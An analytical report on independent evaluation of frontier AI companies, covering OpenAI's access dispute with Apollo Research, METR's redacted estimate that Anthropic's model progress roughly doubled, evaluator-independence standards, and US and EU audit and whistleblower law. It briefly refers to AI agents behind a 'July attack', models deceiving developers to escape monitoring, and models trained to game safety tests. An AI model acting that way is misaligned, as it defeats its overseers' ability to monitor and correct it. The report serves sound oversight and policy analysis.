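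The industry has no settled standard, but OpenAI had plenty of guidance. GovAI and Apollo had both published proposals in September, OpenAI had published its own principles, and Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. More importantly, Altman's promise set its own standard, which was the access OpenAI's employees have. OpenAI already knows what that access includes, such as whether employees can use Slack, and did not need an industry body to define it.

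The argument for starting small is better. Giving outsiders access to a frontier company's models creates security risks, and both sides need to learn how to do it. A six-week pilot is a sensible way to begin, provided the broader assessment follows. OpenAI could make this explanation much more convincing by saying which parts of employee-like access it still intends to provide, and by when. Transluce's provisional plan for early 2027 is the closest thing to a date so far.

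### Apollo's complaint in December

Apollo's access did not deepen, and it soon became the subject of a public dispute. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, complained on social media that OpenAI was treating the "full scope" of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks.

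Chen's word "initial" suggests how both statements could be partly true. OpenAI had always planned to divide Apollo's work into two stages. If it meant to start with a small part of one model's training and widen the access later, Meinke may have mistaken the first stage for the whole plan. But Meinke wrote of the "full scope", and he was in a good position to know what OpenAI had told his team. Even as a first stage, part of one model's training would be less than OpenAI promised Apollo in November, which was selected "models" and "checkpoints", along with monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged.

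If Meinke is right, Apollo could not properly test even its first claim. A developer trains a model in several stages with different kinds of tasks, and a harmful incentive might exist in only one stage. Finding nothing wrong in the stage that OpenAI selected would therefore be little evidence about the others. Apollo would be almost entirely unable to test the third claim, about how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them, because that requires records of staff use rather than training.

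Nightingale similarly wrote in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, that the announcement had already fallen short of Altman's promise, and that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Von Arx founded Nightingale, so the memo is not independent of her criticism in November. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo evidently accepted them as a start, which would help explain why it objected so quickly when OpenAI seemed to be offering less.

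OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. The dispute is awkward for OpenAI partly because, according to Faisal, the company has argued that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo.

As of 5 December the two sides were still negotiating. The pilot is due to last four months, so a long argument over access could use up much of the time Apollo needs. If OpenAI does not widen access, Apollo still has the right to describe the limits, and its reports would have to list most of the four claims as questions it could not assess.

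## Can an evaluator be independent when the company controls access and publication?

Apollo's dispute with OpenAI is about access, but a company that grants access can influence evaluators' work in other ways. It chooses them, sometimes pays them, approves their staff, negotiates the scope, supplies the evidence, redacts the report and decides whether to invite them back. None of this requires bad faith. A company would be careless to give outsiders its training data without vetting them or reading their report before publication.

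An evaluator can still reach its own conclusions under these conditions, and METR appears to have done so at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Letting readers check those conclusions is much harder, because the company often has good reasons to keep the evidence secret.

The most prominent list of safeguards is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. The forum is a group of twelve organisations that work on evaluating AI. More than a hundred people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The letter sets five conditions:

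- Evaluators are independent. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and don't make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Each company takes in several evaluators with different expertise, who may say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited set of reasons.
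- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Some of the signatories work for METR, Transluce and other evaluators, which would benefit from the access the letter demands. But the conditions would also restrict those organisations, for example by ruling out some kinds of income.

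### Choosing and paying the evaluator

A company that chooses its own evaluators can pass over those most likely to embarrass it. This distorts the published record even if nobody softens a report, since the harshest critics may never get to write one. The letter's remedy is to have several evaluators with different views.

That helps only if they really are different. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the forum's members have close ties to one another and to the industry. For example, Rajiv Dattani is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce. OpenAI chose both organisations in November. Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman says much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out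 how to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk.

These ties suggest that the evaluators may share blind spots, but they don't show that any evaluator has softened a finding. Donors who fear a catastrophe could push evaluators to overstate the risks as easily as donors with shares in AI companies could push them to understate them. A more direct protection would be to let someone other than management choose the evaluators, such as the board committee that receives the report.

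Payment creates a more familiar problem, since an evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to keep the client happy. The letter rules out payment that depends on the findings but allows ordinary fees, which a company could end by not hiring the evaluator again. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. Refusing fees reduces an evaluator's dependence but doesn't end it, because the companies still cover computing costs, and METR acknowledges on its website that AI companies give it access and free use of their models for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

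A company that approves an evaluator's individual staff could also block an investigator who has caused it trouble before. OpenAI has this power over Transluce's team, although its stated grounds for using it are sensible. The letter has no separate rule on staffing, but its condition on retaliation would presumably cover an investigator whom a company rejected over an earlier finding. Evaluators could make misuse easier to spot by publishing how many of their staff a company rejected, and why.

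### Setting the scope and controlling the evidence

A report on a narrow question can be entirely accurate and still mislead. METR's narrow scope may be why its August report left out the German wiki. One remedy is for evaluators to list what they could not assess, as Apollo plans to do. The letter's condition on access goes further, because an evaluator with a senior employee's access could follow leads that the agreement did not cover.

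If the company selects the records, the evaluator may see an unrepresentative part of them, as METR and Redwood Research did at first in the summer. They discovered this by checking the records against a random sample of messages, but that check would work less well if the company had also tampered with the messages.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see exactly what the public would not. But METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Evaluators who can search a company's systems themselves are harder to mislead, which is another reason to want employee-like access.

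Redaction affects readers more than evaluators, who have already seen the evidence. The letter would allow it only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. As a safeguard, METR negotiates the right to say whether redactions mattered to its findings. Lucas Sato of METR later explained that the published version of its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and that none of this affected the conclusions. METR used the same right in November 2026 to make a much less reassuring disclosure.

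### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speed-up came from AI itself. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. This could make AI progress outpace safety research.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power for training, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the performance data covered unreleased models, but that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal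 systems.

On 15 October, with only two weeks of the assessment left, Anthropic announced that it had expanded METR's access. It had started giving six METR staff nearly the same use of internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

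The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

acceleration = (growth per year since October 2025) ÷ (growth per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

The answer was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models had therefore improved in one year by about as much as they would have in two at the old rate. The result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR used reasonable alternative analyses, and it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

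Overall, METR thought the most likely figure for well-specified tasks was around 2, and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

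At 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain, so a sceptical reader would want to know what else had persuaded METR. Much of that is missing from the published report. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it had removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

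METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since anyone who fears a faster race should be reluctant to see one company's methods reach the others. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which motive lay behind a given cut. The conditions in the September letter would probably have allowed the redactions to protect intellectual property. The letter does call for a "time-limited" redaction process. That would help a great deal if it means companies must eventually release what they withhold, but it may only mean that they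 must finish redacting by a deadline.

The report is still important because people with substantial inside access, whom Anthropic was not paying, concluded that Anthropic's progress had sped up considerably, and Anthropic did not stop them from publishing that. They also found a difference between Anthropic's public statements and what it had written privately. Its public report in August said the speed-up from AI was substantial, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

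*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the report with the private one, where the central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". Readers who had only the public version could not have known this.

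Readers cannot tell whether METR weighed the hidden evidence well, or whether another evaluator would have settled on 1.3 or 3. They can also learn little from the estimate about open-ended research, because much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and they can't use it to establish how fast other companies are moving. Even so, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had led many people to expect faster progress. Those people were relying largely on METR's reputation.

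### The next invitation

An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody threatens it. During the final edit, for example, it may cut a sentence that expresses doubt.

METR's record at Anthropic is some evidence against this. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risks from automated research were under control. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised Anthropic's survey of how staff used its model, partly for its sample size and how it framed the questions. In an updated version of the review, METR noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, although METR had not examined whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out. Anthropic gave METR more access later that year, so it evidently did not drop METR over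 the criticism. But being criticised for a weak argument is only mildly embarrassing for a company, and METR has not yet published a finding that would force Anthropic to delay a valuable product.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its question with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic can do so because the arrangement is voluntary, but it would invite public criticism. It has publicly promised employee-like access, and OpenAI's dispute with Apollo shows how quickly a complaint about access becomes news. The letter's proposals would make revocation riskier for a company by protecting evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits and giving them funding that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. They don't guarantee an evaluator a place for any length of time, however, and a fixed term of several years would do more to remove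 the worry about renewal.

### AEF-1 and graded assurance

The letter gives AEF-1, the forum's *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. It cites METR's spring report on four companies as an early use of AEF-1. Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds large gaps in the AEF-1 standard. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose whether a competitor of the company owns part of them, but the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. It is lenient about family and friends, and donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. To illustrate, Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who co-founded the company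 under review with his sister and gave her his shares when he left. Their father has backed both the company and the evaluator's organisation, and during the evaluation the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

Most of these gaps would be easy to close. A standard could bar staff from discussing jobs with a company during an assessment and for a year afterwards, and could require donors to declare their holdings. The problem of future access is harder to solve. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 cannot address it, and no rule that binds only the evaluator could, because the company decides whether to grant access.

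Transluce also has its own Independence and Transparency Policy, but Transluce itself judges whether it has followed that policy. The specific terms it has published for its OpenAI pilot are therefore probably more useful to readers than a general commitment to independence.

Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

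Grading every report would be useful because even an honest evaluator can provide weak assurance. Someone who spends six weeks with records that the company selected may report them fairly and still miss the main problem. METR's work at Anthropic could not have reached the top level of assurance, since it lasted eleven weeks and Anthropic limited what METR could see. With a grade on each report, readers would be less likely to mistake a short review for a thorough one.

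### How financial auditing copes

Companies also pay the accounting firms that audit them, and investors still rely on the results. The arrangement has sometimes failed badly. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, until Enron collapsed in 2001. The next year, the United States made independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor, banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and created a body to inspect audit firms.

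AI evaluators work with few of these protections. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts AI lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, so METR might have to recuse itself under similar rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for a public authority and the bank can't remove them.

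Financial auditors also keep most of their evidence confidential and may publish an opinion of only a few pages. Investors accept this because auditors follow settled rules, inspectors can check their files, and an audit firm that does bad work may face a lawsuit. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic have no comparable assurance about the evidence they can't see.

### Objections to outside audits

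Critics of outside audits worry about trade secrets and security, because each person given access to a company's secrets might leak them. In August METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March. In May attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a small group of people could learn the secrets of several competitors.

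Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the material on their own premises and devices, as OpenAI plans to do with Transluce. Many employees already know the same secrets, so a few evaluators under the same controls add relatively little risk. The objection supports controls on evaluators more than it supports keeping them out. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, favours rigorous and secure outside assessments "where appropriate", which in practice lets companies decide when an assessment is appropriate.

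Another objection is that audits could make people feel safer than they are. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that evaluators audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them" and that policymakers increasingly turn to evaluators. A legislator who hears that METR has people inside Anthropic may see less need for a regulator. Gyges suspects that this is intended, and says that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

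METR's November report hardly reassured anyone, however. A quiet report on a narrow question is more likely to reassure readers, because they may take it as general approval. Apollo Research, which does embedded evaluations itself, has warned that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. The September letter and Transluce say that embedded evaluations can't replace other kinds of oversight.

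There are also few qualified evaluators. Two and a half full-time people is a tiny team for one of the world's leading AI companies, and Gyges cites METR's lack of staff as one reason it can't do the job. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture could supply far more people than a nonprofit. But it announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, and the September letter says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The quickest way to get more evaluators may therefore be to accept less independent ones.

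The most serious objection is that the methods are immature. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR on 28 September that there were many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Cotra (2026), who took part in the investigation of the July agents but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature. An auditor needs a definite claim and an agreed way to test it. Cotra says that companies don't usually make claims about risk in a form anyone can cleanly verify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the test.

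AI companies and governments recognise the problem. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it" and that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game. UK AISI reports that an international network of institutes has completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators, but that its members still have open questions about how to evaluate agents.

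Companies shouldn't wait for the science to mature before letting evaluators in, since investigators learned a great deal about the July agents with improvised methods. Cotra argues that evidence about risk should be public, because people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Anthropic's redactions keep some of that evidence from the public. A competent auditor's verdict might be enough if the field's methods were settled, but they aren't, so other researchers need to see the evidence to judge the evaluator's method.

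## Does any law require outside audits or protect staff who talk to evaluators?

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires OpenAI to allow outside audits. Illinois has passed the first state law that will require them, starting in January 2028. A European code of practice that OpenAI has signed currently comes closest, but it calls for outside tests of models, which are less extensive than an audit of the company.

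Employees have some legal protection when they report a serious danger to the authorities or to their superiors. California's law, which matters most for OpenAI's staff, does not protect them for giving information to a private evaluator such as METR.

### California and New York chose disclosure

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, requires AI companies to tell the public whether they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to undergo an audit. Its main duties apply to developers, including OpenAI, that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

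These companies must publish a safety framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When a company releases a new model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing those risks. A company that used no outside evaluators could say so and still comply.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the July attack. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, by default every three months. But the company makes these assessments itself, and the public has no right to see the summaries.

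The law gives some force to voluntary promises, because a company must follow its own published framework and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If OpenAI's framework promised evaluators employee-like access, refusing that access would break the law. But Altman made his promise in a post on X, which is much harder to enforce. A company can also remove a promise from its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

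New York's original RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, required large developers to hire a third party every year for an independent compliance audit, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the act in December 2025 but negotiated changes with lawmakers, and the amended version dropped the audit requirement. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

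California and New York now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both legislatures had advice in favour of audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that California's own working group on frontier AI had recommended them.

### Illinois will require audits from 2028

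Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

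Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* sets out the main audit terms. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, though the company can presumably still pay the auditor a fee. The company must publish a "high-level summary" of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI evaluators have no settled standards yet, so someone will have to write usable ones before 2028.

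How much these audits achieve will depend on what the auditor must judge. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes them as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. Under that reading, an auditor could check whether OpenAI runs the monitoring it says it runs without deciding whether that monitoring is good enough, so a company with a weak framework might pass easily. Crowell & Moring describes the audits more broadly, as an examination of a model's risks and the measures against them. The Illinois attorney general may have to decide which reading is right.

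Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and private citizens can't sue under it, according to Wilson Sonsini. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for a company of OpenAI's size, though a public finding that it had refused an audit would be embarrassing. The act could also matter outside Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as elsewhere.

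### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate those models and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, which OpenAI has signed.

The code's safety and security chapter requires a company to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to doing its own tests. A company may skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it made a reasonable effort to find qualified evaluators and failed. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so companies may be able to use the second exception fairly often.

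The chapter is about tests of a model, so it would not give outsiders the access inside the company that the three researchers want. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so they might not cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

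### The White House accord

In September 2026, OpenAI and five other companies signed an AI safety accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dates followed in early December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the same date, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

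This is the closest thing to a federal audit requirement, but it is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. OpenAI already counts the November agreements towards the accord, so the deadline may change little at the company.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

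### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered mandatory audits since at least June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year, and again every six months. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the powers these auditors would have had:

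- They could demand unredacted material, subject to reasonable security rules.
- They would judge whether a company's measures against catastrophic risk were adequate, as well as whether it had complied with the law.
- They would have to report the limits of their work and any material weakness they found.
- A federal official could order an extra audit after a serious incident.

The draft's terms were in some ways better for auditors than the November agreements, because a company could not have narrowed the questions to a few claims it chose. In exchange, the draft would have blocked state laws on developing AI models for three years, which would probably have removed much of SB 53 and the Illinois audits.

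Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It too included independent audits and aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her version with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

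| Proposal | Who would evaluate | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or outside use | A discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Trahan's bill; Obernolte has not formally joined it |
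| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff's bill |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to providing the standing access that the three researchers want, but it would send in officials rather than the independent auditors they asked for. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the bill would ensure that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise", whereas the researchers use their letter to ask OpenAI to keep a promise.

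None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills, including one that would require outside audits, cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Hashim and colleagues say most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if it passed in spring 2027, it would have little effect before the first Illinois audits.

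### Whom California's whistleblower rules protect

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that these laws do little for an AI researcher who fears something dangerous but legal. The paper also describes how, in 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in company equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

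Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An organisation like METR would have fitted the last description. SB 53 gives staff versions of the first two routes but not the third.

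SB 53 protects "covered employees", whom the California Legislature defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Korbak, Balesni and Wang all worked on safety and would have a good argument that the definition covers them. An engineer in another department who found the same problem might not be covered. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

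The law names four kinds of recipient:

- California's attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and journalists don't fit any of these categories. Neither does the UK's AI Security Institute, because it belongs to a foreign government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also evaluates models, should count because it is part of the federal government.

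The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. One is that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

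The July attack caused far less harm than that, but an employee could still argue that it revealed a risk of something much worse. It would be harder to argue that the law covers a general decline in monitorability, because such a decline makes many dangers harder to notice but is not itself a specific danger.

The other ground is that the company has violated SB 53. This may be easier to show, because a company violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. An employee who saw colleagues skip a promised safety check would not need to prove that anyone was in danger.

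### Other laws and OpenAI's own policy

California's general whistleblower law protects all employees, including those outside SB 53's narrow definition. It covers reports of legal violations to government agencies and to people inside the company who can deal with them. It doesn't cover reports to private evaluators.

Illinois's whistleblower rules, which take effect in January, include confidential reporting channels and protections for staff who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law borrows heavily from California's. Illinois may therefore end up requiring companies to admit auditors without clearly protecting an employee who tells those auditors more than the company wanted. New York lawmakers removed the whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before it passed, according to MultiState.

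There is no equivalent federal law yet. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report AI dangers or violations to federal officials, Congress or their superiors at the company, so it would not protect someone who went only to METR. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the bills it was considering, and the act doesn't appear to have become law since.

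OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the *Right to Warn* letter. The policy offers several internal channels, including an anonymous hotline, and bars retaliation against employees who use them in good faith. It also recognises their right to go to government agencies, but does not give them general permission to share confidential material with outside researchers. The three dismissed researchers' request for clear rules on working with outside safety groups addresses this gap.

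### One document, four recipients

Suppose an OpenAI safety employee who works in California has a document showing that the company skipped a check its published framework requires. The employee has good reason to think this violates SB 53.

SB 53 clearly bars OpenAI from punishing the employee for sending the document to the state attorney general, or from using a confidentiality agreement to prevent the disclosure. A federal trade secrets law also protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation.

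Sending it to the Safety and Security Committee is probably safe, but less certain. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, while the employee works for the business beneath it, so a court might have to decide whether the committee's members have "authority over" the employee. Their power to delay a release suggests that they do, though supervising a company's safety isn't quite the same as supervising its staff. The anonymous internal process that SB 53 requires is a more certain way to reach the company's leaders. An employee who uses it needs only a good-faith belief that there is a problem, and the company must send them monthly updates. Every quarter, the company must also share the reports with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

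An employee needs OpenAI's permission to share a document with a contracted evaluator. If OpenAI has approved the employee to talk to Apollo and the document is within the agreed scope, sending it breaks no rule. But OpenAI can withdraw that permission, and SB 53 does not protect an employee who goes beyond it, however important the document is. An evaluator could pass the information to the Safety and Security Committee, as Transluce is free to do, but it is unclear whether SB 53 would then protect the employee who supplied it.

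The SAFE AI Act could change this as a side effect. Its embedded evaluators would work for the federal government, so an employee who gave one of them the document would be disclosing it to a federal authority, and SB 53 already protects such disclosures. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on private organisations. Unless those bills named the organisations as protected recipients, staff might have to be more careful with their company's auditors than with federal officials.

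SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who sends the document to a researcher with no contract, and OpenAI hasn't given permission to share it. OpenAI could treat the disclosure as an ordinary breach of confidentiality, even if the document were accurate and the researcher kept it secret. An investigator can also lose access when a project ends, so someone who is allowed to see certain records in August may have no right to see similar ones in September.

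An employee might be dismissed after sending the document to both the attorney general and an outside researcher. To win a lawsuit, the employee would first have to show that the protected report to the attorney general contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That standard is demanding, but OpenAI could cite the unauthorised disclosure to the researcher as its reason.

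No court appears to have ruled on the dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang. If they sued under SB 53, contact with METR or another private group would not be enough by itself to support their claim. They would have a stronger case if they had also warned managers about a danger the law covers and could show that those warnings contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to produce convincing evidence of the misconduct, which it has so far described only in general terms.

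## How do the call for audits and the allegation bear on each other?

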